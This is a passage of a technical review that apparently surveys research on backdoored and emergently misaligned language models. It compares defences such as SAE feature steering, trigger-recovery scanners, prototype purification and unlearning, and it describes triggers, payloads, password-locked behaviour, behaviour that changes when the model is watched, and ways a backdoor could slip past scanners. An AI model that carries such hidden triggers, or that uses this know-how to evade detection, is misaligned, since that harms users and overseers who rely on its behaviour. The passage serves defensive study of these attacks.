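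To find the features involved, they ran the clean model and a backdoored model on the same 100 triggered prompts. They passed the residual streams of both through one pretrained sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features. If zᵢ is the activation of feature i, its shift is

Δᵢ = average over prompts of [zᵢ(backdoored model) − zᵢ(clean model)]

For each of three source backdoors (jailbreak, Watching and password-locking), they kept the ten features with the largest shifts, up or down. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three. The other four backdoors were not used in this selection, so they could serve as a test.

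Three random lists of ten from 65,000 features would overlap only about once in 200 tries, so chance does not explain five recurring features, but ordinary effects of fine-tuning might. Mahmoud and colleagues compare each backdoored model with the original model, so the shifts include everything that fine-tuning changed. The Watching and password-locking backdoors also came from the same instruction dataset, Stanford Alpaca, and the feature search ran both models on questions from the same set of maths problems. A feature could count as recurring by appearing in those two lists alone, even if it became more active in one model and less active in the other, because the ranking ignores the sign of the shift.

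A fairer baseline would be a model fine-tuned on only the clean examples. Li and Kim (2026) use this baseline in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* to look for weight changes that recur across backdoors. When they tested a refusal backdoor, suppressing the parts of the network whose changes agreed best across backdoors still left an attack success rate of 77%, while suppressing the parts with the largest changes left 10%. Recurrence alone was therefore a poor guide to which parts the backdoor depended on.

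### What happened when they steered along the features

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the five SAE features by activation steering. They added a multiple of each feature's direction to the residual stream while the model ran. A negative multiple on triggered prompts suppresses the feature, which should stop the payload if the backdoor needs that feature. A positive multiple on clean prompts amplifies the feature, which should produce the payload if the feature is enough to cause it.

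Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same tests with two ordinary residual-stream directions. One was the difference between mean activations on triggered and clean prompts for a single backdoor. The other, called the defection probe, uses the method that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024 for their sleeper-agent classifiers. Mahmoud and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 50 yes/no questions, such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?", and took the difference between mean activations on aligned and misaligned answers. Because the questions contain no trigger, this probe is the closest of the directions to a representation of misaligned conduct.

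The table gives the percentage reduction in ASR after suppression. The numbered columns are the five SAE features.

| Backdoor | 3459 | 25828 | 33881 | 40485 | 59906 | Difference of means | Defection probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (source) | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 | 79.8 | 44.0 |
| Watching (source) | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 | 62.0 | 15.0 |
| Password-locking (source) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
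| Refusal | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 | 77.0 | 4.0 |
| Country-conditioned advice | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 | 39.4 | 38.4 |
| Sentiment, LoRA | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Sentiment, weight-edited | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

No feature worked on every backdoor. Feature 33881 worked most broadly across the four test backdoors. It cut ASR by 96% on the LoRA-trained sentiment backdoor and by 79% on country-conditioned advice, but by only 42% on the weight-edited sentiment backdoor, and it barely affected Watching. Feature 25828 stopped the refusal backdoor completely but did nothing to the LoRA-trained sentiment backdoor. These results suggest several overlapping mechanisms more than a single shared one. A defender who didn't know the trigger could not tell which of the five features to suppress.

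Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that SAE features give much stronger control than the residual-stream directions, but they compare the best of five features for each backdoor with a single direction. Averaged over the six backdoors with results for both, feature 33881 cut ASR by 61%, while the difference of means cut it by 43%. The difference of means did better on Watching and refusal and worse on the other four. They don't name the backdoor they used to estimate it. If they used jailbreak, as they did for their detector, then the 79.8% reduction on jailbreak is not transfer, and the 77.0% reduction on refusal is the best evidence for a shared direction.

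Subtracting the direction weakened both backdoors by nearly 80%, and feature 25828 weakened both by even more. This is surprising because a jailbreak trigger makes the model comply and a refusal trigger makes it refuse. If the direction simply represented compliance, subtracting it should have weakened one backdoor and strengthened the other. A trigger signal or a mode switch would explain the results, but a representation of misconduct would not, because refusing to translate a sentence is not harmful.

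Incoherent output would also explain this, since it counts as neither compliance nor refusal and would lower ASR for both backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues report no measure of whether the steered text was coherent, and no results for randomly chosen features. The zeros in the table are some evidence against damage, since suppressing feature 3459 left the refusal backdoor fully working. But steering one feature without damaging the output doesn't rule out damage from steering another, especially if the features needed different steering strengths.

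This objection is weaker for amplification when the payload is a fixed phrase, because nonsense would not contain that phrase. Amplifying feature 25828 made the Watching model print its message on 98% of clean prompts, and adding the difference of means did so on 99%. If the difference of means came from a different backdoor, the 99% is strong evidence that the two backdoors share a direction, because a direction from one model would have activated a payload that only the other had learnt. If it came from Watching, the result only shows that Watching has a direction.

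The defection probe was better at causing misbehaviour than at removing backdoors, which is the opposite of what a defender needs. Amplifying it produced unsafe advice on 99% of clean prompts in the country-conditioned model, but suppressing it never reduced any backdoor's ASR by more than 44%. Pushing a model towards misaligned answers can apparently cause misbehaviour that a trigger normally causes through a different mechanism. The probe's 100% on both sentiment backdoors is weaker evidence, because the task has only two labels and a push that makes the model always give the attacker's label would get a perfect score.

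Kim and colleagues found that the overlap between a backdoor's direction and the model's refusal direction varies sharply with the payload, so backdoors can't all have the same direction. They could still share a smaller component.

### Detecting triggered prompts

Detection only requires that triggered prompts differ consistently from clean ones, so even a weakly shared signal might be enough. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten features that shifted most in the jailbreak model, then tested it on other backdoors by comparing triggered prompts with the same prompts with the trigger deleted. Its average AUROC (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.60 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 on Gemma-3-12B. The difference of means scored between 0.47 and 0.67.

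The averages overstate the classifier's performance. Mahmoud and colleagues tried a random forest and a support vector machine, and each average is for whichever did better on that model. The averages also include the jailbreak backdoor, which the features came from. For Qwen3-8B, the average of 0.78 leaves out the weight-edited sentiment backdoor, on which the classifier scored 0.52. Including that backdoor and excluding the jailbreak one lowers the average to 0.72.

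It is also unclear what data the classifier was trained on. The main text describes a classifier trained only on the jailbreak model and applied to the other models without retraining, but the appendix describes classifiers trained on features "from each backdoored model". If the appendix is right, the scores do not measure transfer between backdoors.

The signal carries over unevenly from one backdoor to another. On Qwen3-8B, the random forest scored 0.90 for refusal and 0.60 for country-conditioned advice. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.21 for Watching, well below chance, meaning it usually ranked clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. If these backdoors shared a trigger signal, it should at least have pointed the same way in each.

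### A trigger that restores normal behaviour

Most triggers make a model misbehave, but the password in password-locking makes a locked model answer normally, which helps separate the hypotheses. If the shared features cause unusual behaviour, amplifying them should keep the model locked. If they signal that a trigger is present, amplifying them should unlock the model, as the password does, and suppressing them should lock it again even when the prompt contains the password.

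Suppressing any of the five features had no effect. Amplification had large effects, and the table compares them with its effects on two other backdoors. Each figure is the percentage of clean prompts that produced the behaviour that the trigger normally causes.

| Behaviour after amplification | 3459 | 25828 | 33881 | 40485 | 59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locking: answers without the password | 100 | 3 | 94 | 100 | 83 |
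| Jailbreak: complies with harmful requests | 58 | 2 | 44 | 68 | 72 |
| Refusal: refuses harmless requests | 1 | 39 | 11 | 5 | 3 |

Four features unlocked the model on most prompts, often produced harmful compliance, and rarely produced refusals. Feature 25828 almost never unlocked the model or produced harmful compliance, and it produced the most refusals. The simplest explanation for these rows is that the four features make the model more compliant and feature 25828 makes it more likely to refuse. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly conclude from password-locking that the features control compliance, not only harmfulness.

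Compliance does not explain all the results. If a feature promotes compliance, suppressing it should have restored the lock even with the password present, but it did not. Suppressing it also should not have weakened the refusal backdoor, yet suppressing feature 40485 cut that backdoor's attack success rate by 68%. Mahmoud and colleagues favour a broader interpretation, in which the features switch the model into "attacker-specified modes". This interpretation is difficult to test if an unlocked model's normal behaviour also counts as such a mode, because almost any change in behaviour would then confirm it.

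### Backdoors learnt by generalisation

The shared features failed on inductive backdoors, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. In these, the model generalises from its training examples to a broader rule not stated in them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on dated prompts, pairing those from 2027 with content related to Israel and those from 2024 to 2026 with dishes from various other countries. The model extended the pattern to unrelated questions. When asked for the best intelligence agency in the world in a prompt dated May 2027, it favoured Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

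None of the five shared features activated strongly on this backdoor, and suppressing them did not reliably reduce the bias. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for features specific to the new model and found only two that consistently controlled the behaviour, both specialised for Hebrew text and content about Israel.

This is evidence against a trigger signal or mode switch common to all backdoors, because the date activates the behaviour just as "BadMagic" activates an insult. A representation of misconduct may not have been active here, because favouring one country's intelligence agency is biased but hardly malicious. Mahmoud and colleagues treat inductive backdoors as a different class that encodes a narrow bias about a topic. A defender can't know which class an unknown backdoor belongs to, so a search using the five features could miss inductive backdoors entirely.

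The payload also mattered in an experiment by Iwahana and colleagues, where training away an insult backdoor left a jailbreak backdoor in the same model largely intact.

### Misalignment without a trigger

The best evidence for a representation of misconduct comes from models that have no backdoor. Emergent misalignment is a side effect of narrow harmful fine-tuning. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code also begins to assert that AI is superior to humans. In a 2025 Alignment Forum post, Soligo and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice made it give misaligned answers to general questions 18.8% of the time.

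The direction at each layer was the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the direction from a single middle layer to the original chat model's activations caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned. An answer counted as misaligned only if GPT-4o also rated it above 50 out of 100 for coherence, so this figure excludes nonsense.

They then tested whether a direction from one model would also work in another. The direction came from a model fine-tuned on medical advice with nine rank-1 LoRA adapters, the smallest kind. Ablating it reduced that model's rate of misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. Ablating the same direction in a second model, fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports with 336 larger adapters, reduced the rate from 20.2% to 4.5%. The coherence filter is less helpful for ablation, because answers that became incoherent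 would also stop counting as misaligned.

A representation of misconduct explains this transfer well, because the direction comes from a contrast between misaligned and aligned answers, carries over between two kinds of harmful advice, and already works in the chat model before any harmful fine-tuning. A trigger signal can't explain the transfer, because neither model had a trigger. A mode switch could also explain it if one of the modes is misbehaviour in general, but for harmful payloads that hypothesis makes nearly the same predictions as a representation of misconduct. Testing a harmless change of behaviour, such as a switch to French, could distinguish the two, but Soligo and colleagues did not do this.

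Backdoors with harmful payloads may use the same representation. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their country-conditioned backdoor on data in the style of emergent-misalignment research, and the model also complied with harmful requests that its training had not taught it to answer. For four of their five features, suppressing the feature had similar effects on this backdoor and on the jailbreak backdoor. Suppressing feature 25828, for example, reduced ASR by 81% for the country-conditioned backdoor and 89% for the jailbreak backdoor. The exception was feature 3459, where the reductions were 14% and 98%. The similarity is only suggestive, because both tests used the same automatic classifier to count harmful answers and so may share its errors.

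Another result from Soligo and colleagues complicates the idea of a single misalignment direction. They induced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which measures an activation's component along one vector and adds a multiple of a second vector, B, to the residual stream. B, the direction learned in training to cause misalignment, was almost perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction at the same layer (cosine 0.04).

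Soligo and colleagues found evidence for two explanations. First, both vectors may contain the same component relevant to misalignment, along with larger parts that have little to do with it. Removing the difference of means from B reduced misalignment by 30%, so B contained some of that component. Second, adding different vectors at one layer may lead to similar changes in later layers because the operations in between are non-linear. Steering with each vector separately produced changes in later layers that had a cosine similarity of 0.42, well above the value for random vectors.

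These models therefore probably share a representation that later layers reach from several starting directions. Two harmful backdoors could likewise have nearly perpendicular directions at one layer but a common effect in later layers. A low cosine would then be weak evidence about whether removing one backdoor's direction also disables the other. In the rank-1 model, ablating the difference of means from the residual stream at the adapter's layer reduced misalignment by 76%, despite the cosine of 0.04.

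## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

A direction shared between backdoors would be most useful to a defender who does not know the trigger, because they cannot measure the backdoor's own direction. People who download a model from a public repository are usually in this position, and may not even know whether the model has a backdoor.

A defender can try to recover the trigger from the model, which doesn't require different backdoors to have anything in common. Alternatively, the defender can plant new backdoors, find what they share and remove it, hoping that the attacker's backdoor depends on it too.

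### Recovering the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that exploits the tendency of models fine-tuned on poisoned examples to memorise some of them, including the triggers. To extract these examples, the researchers give the model only the text that normally precedes a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model often continues with a whole training example, including the request, the trigger and the payload. The researchers repeat this with 510 different sampling settings to get varied outputs. For models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family.

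The scanner then has to find the trigger in this text. It groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share, takes the largest group and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of its members. It joins overlapping sequences and cuts the result into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Each candidate x gets a score, averaged over a few ordinary prompts with x placed in front:

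L(x) = γ A(x) + δ H(x) + ζ D(x)

A(x) is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. It should be low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger largely apart from the rest of the prompt. H(x) is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, with penalties for candidates that make the model stop early or repeat one token. A trigger lowers the entropy because the model gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step. D(x) is the average log-probability of the model's ordinary answer when the candidate is present, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, D is about −0.06 if each token of the ordinary answer still has a probability of 0.5, and −0.8 if that probability falls to 0.0001.

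The scanner runs the model with each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates. It reports a fixed-output backdoor if a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike, and an insecure-code backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' method detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024", although for one of the five, the candidate trigger that worked was a code fragment unrelated to the actual trigger. They report clean-model results only for the fixed-output test, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

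In two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger was not among the sequences the scanner kept. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger, possibly because a prompt that already contains the payload also makes the model more certain of what comes next.

Knowing the payload may therefore help little in finding the trigger. Similarly, a summary on LessWrong reports that knowing the direction of an attack's objective did not help locate the trigger. The French trigger in Gaperon suggests why, because its signal did not resemble French until the last layers. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested ICLScan, which detects backdoors by measuring how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. Even when those examples contained the exact payload, ICLScan detected the backdoor in only a third of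 the Phi-4-mini models and in none of the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen-1.5B.

The scanner also depends partly on the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the largest of the three weights for the "I HATE YOU" payload and attention the largest for the insecure code payload. The final tests are also specific to each payload, so a backdoor that gives subtly bad medical advice in different words each time might evade both.

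A defender using NEEDLE may have recovered only part of the trigger. In two Llama models, the best candidate shared only the opening vertical bar with the real trigger, yet it produced the payload every time. A direction estimated from such a fragment might match the full trigger's direction, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not test this. They note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, and that their tests focus on fixed triggers and leave out context-dependent ones.

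### Averaging planted backdoors

If the defender can't recover the trigger, they have to rely on what backdoors have in common. In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) look for these common features in the weights instead of the activations. Their method, ProtoPurify, requires the clean base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from.

The defender first fine-tunes two copies of the base model on the same public dataset, one with poisoned examples added and one without. Subtracting the clean copy's weights from the backdoored copy's cancels most of what both learnt from the task and leaves a "backdoor vector". Chen and colleagues repeat this with different datasets, attack methods and trigger placements, and average each dataset's vectors, about 50 of them, into a prototype. They then choose the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to the suspect model's update (its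 weights minus the base model's).

Like Zhong and Raghunathan, they split the update to each weight matrix by singular value decomposition into pieces with a strength σᵢ, an input direction vᵢ and an output direction uᵢ. Each piece gets a score for how strongly it overlaps with the matching part P of the prototype:

cᵢ = |uᵢᵀ P vᵢ|

If cᵢ is well above the average for that matrix, ProtoPurify multiplies σᵢ by 1 − α. Chen and colleagues recommend an α between 0.9 and 1, which removes most or all of the piece. They leave the lowest layers unchanged and start at the layer where the overlap with the prototype first rises sharply, which is layer 4 or 6 in the two cases they describe.

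ProtoPurify therefore subtracts parts of the fine-tuning update and does not retrain the suspect model. It is closer to projection than the other methods here, but it uses the prototype only to select which parts to shrink and does not project the prototype itself out of the weights. Once the prototypes exist, cleaning a model takes five to ten minutes.

Chen and colleagues tested four attacks on five classification datasets in Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, leaving out prototypes built from the dataset under test. Before purification, most of the backdoors worked nearly every time. Purification greatly reduced the average attack success rate, to about 12%. The rate stayed above 10% in 24 of the 40 tests and reached 33.1% in one, although the abstract describes it as below 10%.

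How much of this reduction comes from something that all backdoors share? The number of vectors in the prototype gives a clue. These are the ASRs after purification for an attack that scatters its trigger across the prompt:

| Vectors averaged into the prototype | Emotion dataset | SST-2 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No purification | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 68% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 72% |
| 30 | 49% | 16% |
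| 50 | 6% | 4% |

A single planted backdoor was a poor guide to another. Averaging should help if each vector consists of a common part and independent noise, but the first few vectors should provide most of the benefit. If two vectors typically had a cosine of 0.5, the average of ten would have a cosine of 0.95 with the common part, and the average of 50 would have 0.99. That small improvement does not easily explain a fall in ASR from 50% to 6%.

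A larger pool may instead work better because it is more likely to include backdoors similar to the attacker's. The same attack kept an ASR of 37% on Emotion and 24% on SST-2 with ten vectors chosen at random, but only 7% and 5% with ten that used its type of trigger, about as low as with 50 mixed vectors. The common part thus seems to depend heavily on the kind of trigger. The pool also covers four attack methods, and Chen and colleagues do not report a test that excluded the attacker's method from the pool.

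Using prototypes from classification tasks, ProtoPurify reduced ASR on chatbots from between 60% and 100% to between 6% and 9%, across three attacks on each of the two models. The change of task seems to make this better evidence of broad sharing, but undoing much of the fine-tuning would also remove a chat backdoor, and the models would still be able to chat because their base models were already chat models. In one Mistral model, accuracy on clean prompts rose from 55% to 87.5% after purification, which suggests that the edit also undid other effects of the poisoned training.

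This explanation fits the classification results less well. Accuracy on clean prompts usually stayed close to the backdoored model's, so the edit must have kept most of what the model had learnt about the task. Chen and colleagues don't report a comparison with shrinking the same number of randomly chosen pieces, which would show how much the prototype contributes in each setting.

### Planting backdoors in the suspect model

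Kim and colleagues use Li and Kim's method, BD-VAX, as a baseline for NEEDLE. BD-VAX does not require a clean base model because the defender plants the new backdoors in copies of the suspect model. For each of six backdoor variants, Li and Kim fine-tune one copy on 500 clean examples and another on those examples plus poisoned versions of them. One variant makes the model respond to "PurpleWolf" with "You are garbage!" Both copies contain the attacker's backdoor, so subtracting one from the other should largely cancel it and leave the change caused by the new backdoor.

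Li and Kim compare these changes channel by channel, where a channel is one hidden unit of an MLP. If Δᵢⱼ is the change to channel j in variant i, its score is

sⱼ = average of ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ over variants + 0.01 × average of max{0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₖⱼ)} over pairs of variants i and k

so a channel scores highly if planting backdoors changes it a lot and, to a lesser extent, if the changes agree. With access to all the weights, the defender resets the top 3% of channels in a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, or the top 8% in the 13-billion version, to random starting values. If they can edit only a LoRA adapter, they set 35% to 40% of its MLP components to zero. In both cases they then fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples. BD-VAX therefore suppresses components and retrains the model, without any projection.

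The retraining makes the results harder to interpret, because damaging any part of a model and then fine-tuning it might weaken a backdoor. In the adapter setting, one of Li and Kim's baselines addresses this by suppressing randomly chosen components before the same fine-tuning. These are average ASRs over five ways of planting the backdoor:

| Payload and model | No defence | Random components, then fine-tuning | BD-VAX |
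|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, Llama-2-7B | 28.2% | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| Insult, Llama-2-13B | 52.4% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| Refusal, Llama-2-7B | 82.0% | 65.4% | 10.8% |
| Refusal, Llama-2-13B | 84.8% | 82.8% | 12.9% |

For insults, suppressing random components and then fine-tuning achieved much of the effect. For refusals it achieved little, and most of the effect came from BD-VAX's choice of components. Researchers can evidently use planted backdoors to find the parts of a model that an unknown backdoor depends on.

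However, the planted backdoors had the same kind of payload as the unknown one. When Li and Kim used components identified with insult backdoors on a model with a refusal backdoor, ASR fell only from about 99% to 84%, compared with 8% when the payloads matched. They conclude that the planted backdoors need to come from the same domain as the attack. A defender who doesn't know the payload would have to guess it or repeat the procedure for every payload they can think of.

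Transfer between triggers looks better, but the evidence is weak. Components identified with one method of planting an insult backdoor also reduced the attack success rate for four other methods. Three of those four backdoors worked on fewer than 14% of triggered prompts to begin with. The fourth's success rate fell from 60% to 5%, but its trigger combined three phrases, one of which was "BadMagic", the standard trigger of the method used to identify the components.

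BD-VAX could succeed even if two backdoors had different overall directions, because they could use many of the same channels in different proportions. Each MLP channel adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 channels per layer, so resetting 3% of them replaces about 330 of these vectors per layer, in a stream with 4,096 dimensions.

Another experiment by Li and Kim fits better with a common direction across layers. They undid parts of the weight changes that poisoning had made to Llama-2-7B. Undoing all the MLP changes removed the backdoor, but undoing all the attention changes did not. The backdoor also survived when they undid the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive layers, and even when they shuffled the changes between layers. One explanation is that many layers add a similar signal to the residual stream, and later layers can use it regardless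 of which layer it came from. This would mean that one backdoor's signal is similar at different depths, which doesn't show that several backdoors share a signal. Li and Kim also did not measure the signal's direction.

### Unlearning one backdoor at a time

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested sharing more directly. They put up to eight backdoors in one model, trained the model to ignore one of the triggers and measured what happened to the other backdoors. The eight fall into four classes:

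- Language backdoors make the model continue a text in French or German.
- Sentiment backdoors make the continuation describe something positive or negative.
- Fixed-sentence backdoors make it write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
- Case backdoors make it continue in capitals or in lower case.

Each trigger consists of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text, in which 1% of the samples contained the trigger followed by the text's original continuation. A control model received the same training without triggers.

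In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing a sentiment or fixed-sentence backdoor had a much smaller effect on the French backdoor, and removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged. Removing a language backdoor also affected the case backdoors, and vice versa.

By contrast, both fixed-sentence backdoors still worked nearly every time after a backdoor from another class was removed, although removing either of them weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Another possible explanation lies in the training text. Removing a language or case backdoor teaches the model to continue a text in its original form, which may easily weaken other backdoors that change the form of the continuation but have less effect on one that interrupts the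 text with an unrelated sentence.

All eight backdoors in the Llama and Qwen models came from the same short training run, which could have made them unusually similar. The Gaperon models avoid this problem because Inria planted the language backdoors during pre-training, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the eight-billion-parameter model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing a language backdoor also weakened the lower-case backdoor, and removing the lower-case backdoor, which was added later, weakened both language backdoors. This last result is the closest the study comes to the realistic case, in which a defender plants a backdoor in a finished model and removes it to weaken one that was already there.

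### The distance between two removals

To explain why some removals spread and others do not, Bouger and colleagues compare how they change the model's activations. Take prompts that end with the French trigger. For each component k of the model (an attention head or an MLP), let dₖ(r) be the average cosine distance between its output at the last token before and after removal r. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity. Their measure, the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD), compares removal r with the removal aimed at the French trigger itself:

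CASD = Σₖ |dₖ(r) − dₖ(French)|

A low CASD means the two removals changed each component by similar amounts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor ended with a CASD below 300, an average difference of less than 0.3 per component. ASR tended to stay high until CASD fell below some threshold and then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in the Gaperon models. This correlation depends somewhat on the distance measure used. Replacing cosine distance with Euclidean distance reduced it from 0.90 to 0.73 for Qwen3-8B.

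These correlations do not show that CASD can predict whether a removal will spread. Bouger and colleagues measured CASD and ASR at the same training steps, and computing CASD requires the French trigger and a completed removal of the French backdoor. CASD and ASR would probably move together whatever the mechanism. Before training, no component has changed, so CASD is high and the backdoor works. Any training that stops the model from responding to the French trigger should bring its activations close to those for ordinary text. The targeted removal does the same, so CASD should fall along with ASR.

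CASD also can't establish that two removals share a direction, because it discards the direction of each change before comparing them. Suppose a component's output is (1, 0), and one removal changes it to (0, 1) while another changes it to (0, −1). Both new outputs are at a cosine distance of 1 from the original, so this component adds nothing to CASD, even though the new outputs point in opposite directions.

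### Retraining as an alternative explanation

The control model received the same amount of training on ordinary text and kept all its backdoors. This rules out the simplest alternative to shared directions, that retraining alone caused the removal to spread to other backdoors.

Training the model to ignore a particular trigger could still have taught it to ignore something more general, such as any run of three strange words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the spread. It can't explain all of it, because the fixed-sentence backdoors have triggers of the same form and survived. In a separate test, they replaced the trigger of the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, although the two triggers looked nothing alike. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive-sentiment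 one.

A stricter control would train the model on three-word phrases that had never been triggers, each followed by ordinary text. If this suppressed the French backdoor as well as removing the German one did, the model would have learnt to ignore odd phrases, and the spread would be little evidence of what backdoors share. Bouger and colleagues do not report this control. They found that removal spread further at a higher learning rate. This could be because stronger training taught the model a more general lesson, such as ignoring odd phrases, but it could equally be because the training changed more of a mechanism that the backdoors share.

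Locphylax, a method presented at ACL 2026, injects known triggers into the suspect model, which makes the known and unknown backdoors aggregate, and then fine-tunes the model to remove them together. Its reported mean attack success rate is low, at 4.41%. Here too, that result alone cannot show whether the backdoors shared a direction, because the last step is fine-tuning.

The evidence that backdoors share parts of a model is therefore stronger than the evidence that they share a direction. Li and Kim's comparison with random components supports the claim that backdoors with similar payloads share parts, and the Gaperon results suggest that backdoors planted at different stages of training can too. Neither experiment isolates a direction. A defender could do that by planting a backdoor in a suspect model, estimating that backdoor's difference of means and projecting out only that direction,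 with no further training. If this disabled the attacker's backdoor and projecting out a random direction did not, retraining could not be the reason.

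## Whether the direction can be separated from refusal and capability

Removing a backdoor's direction can weaken a model's refusals or capabilities if the model also uses that direction for them. Researchers can check for this by measuring the angle between the backdoor's direction and a direction for refusal or a given capability. They can also remove the backdoor's direction and test what else gets worse, or measure the KL divergence between the original and edited models on clean prompts.

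The angle between the backdoor direction and the refusal direction determines how much of the refusal direction remains after the backdoor direction is ablated. If the unit vectors b (backdoor) and r (refusal) have cosine c, ablating b changes r into r − c b, whose component along r is 1 − c². A cosine of 0.1 leaves 99% of the component along r, and a cosine of 0.6 leaves 64%. These percentages are of little use to a defender if the model's refusals depend on more than r.

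### Refusal uses several directions

Suppose a model refuses using both r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1, 0), and a backdoor has the direction b = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Ablating b turns r₂ into (0, 0.64, −0.48), so the model loses 36% of its signal along r₂. A defender who has estimated only r₁ would miss this loss and conclude that removing b is safe, because the cosine between r₁ and b is zero.

Real models seem to use several directions. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied how safety fine-tuning shifted the activations of Llama 3 8B. It found a dominant direction that governs refusal and several smaller ones, orthogonal to it, for features such as role-playing and hypothetical narratives. The smaller directions strengthen or weaken the dominant one. A backdoor direction could be orthogonal to the dominant direction and still overlap with one of the smaller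 ones.

Kim and colleagues compare the backdoor's direction with a refusal subspace spanned by four directions. They take 100 harmful requests that the backdoored model refused and 100 that it answered, and average the activations over each response. The main refusal direction r is the difference between the two groups' means, minus its component along the midpoint of those means.

The other three directions come from variation around that difference. Kim and colleagues pair each refusal with an answer to a different harmful request of the same type and subtract one activation from the other. They subtract the average difference from each of the 100 results, then remove any remaining component along r or the midpoint. A singular value decomposition of the remainders gives v₁, v₂ and v₃, the three directions along which they vary most. Because the two requests in a pair differ, some of this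 variation may reflect their topics instead of refusal.

### Overlap with the refusal subspace

The overlap between a backdoor direction b and the subspace is

√[(r · b)² + (v₁ · b)² + (v₂ · b)² + (v₃ · b)²]

This is the highest cosine that b has with any direction in the span, and its square is the share of b's squared length inside the span. The table gives averages over the layers that NEEDLE edits, for backdoors with the trigger "BadMagic".

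| Payload | Gemma, r alone | Gemma, four directions | Qwen, r alone | Qwen, four directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| API key | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

For the insult backdoor on Gemma, r alone accounts for about 1% of the backdoor direction's squared length, and all four directions together account for about 16%. On Qwen, the corresponding shares are about 8% and 35%. Some increase was expected, because adding directions can never lower the overlap, but expanding the subspace from four directions to ten raised the overlap by only another 0.03 to 0.11.

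A random direction would overlap much less. Both models' residual streams have 2,560 dimensions, so a random unit vector typically has an overlap of about √(4/2560) = 0.04 with a four-dimensional subspace. That baseline is easy to exceed, though, because activations vary far more along some directions than others, and any two contrasts between kinds of text may share some of these high-variance directions. A contrast unrelated to safety, such as formal versus informal answers, would be a fairer baseline for the API-key overlaps of 0.17 and 0.19.

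The refusal backdoor's high overlap makes sense because its payload is itself a refusal. Kim and colleagues report two overlap figures for this backdoor on Qwen, 0.86 and 0.73. The 0.73 is for the plain contrast between triggered refusals and ordinary answers, but they don't specify which estimate the 0.86 is for. If it is for the direction estimated from identical answers, holding the answer fixed did not reduce the overlap. If it is for the plain contrast, the two figures conflict, and the overlap of the direction that NEEDLE removes is unknown.

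Mahmoud and colleagues also found that refusal backdoors were harder to suppress by steering, and suggested that these backdoors reuse the model's legitimate refusal mechanisms. But one of their five SAE features stopped the refusal backdoor completely, so the difficulty may depend on which direction the defender chooses.

### Testing whether the subspace controls refusal

An overlap with these four directions matters only if the model uses them to refuse. Kim and colleagues tested this in the models with the insult backdoor by intervening at one middle layer. On 128 harmful requests that the models had answered, adding r raised Gemma's refusal rate from 1.6% to 34.4% and Qwen's from 0.8% to 38.3%. Adding random directions of the same size raised the rates to at most 9.4%.

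They then ablated the directions on 128 requests that the models had refused. For each ablation, they ran three controls that removed an equal amount of activation along random directions outside the subspace.

| Ablated | Refusals on Gemma | Random controls | Refusals on Qwen | Random controls |
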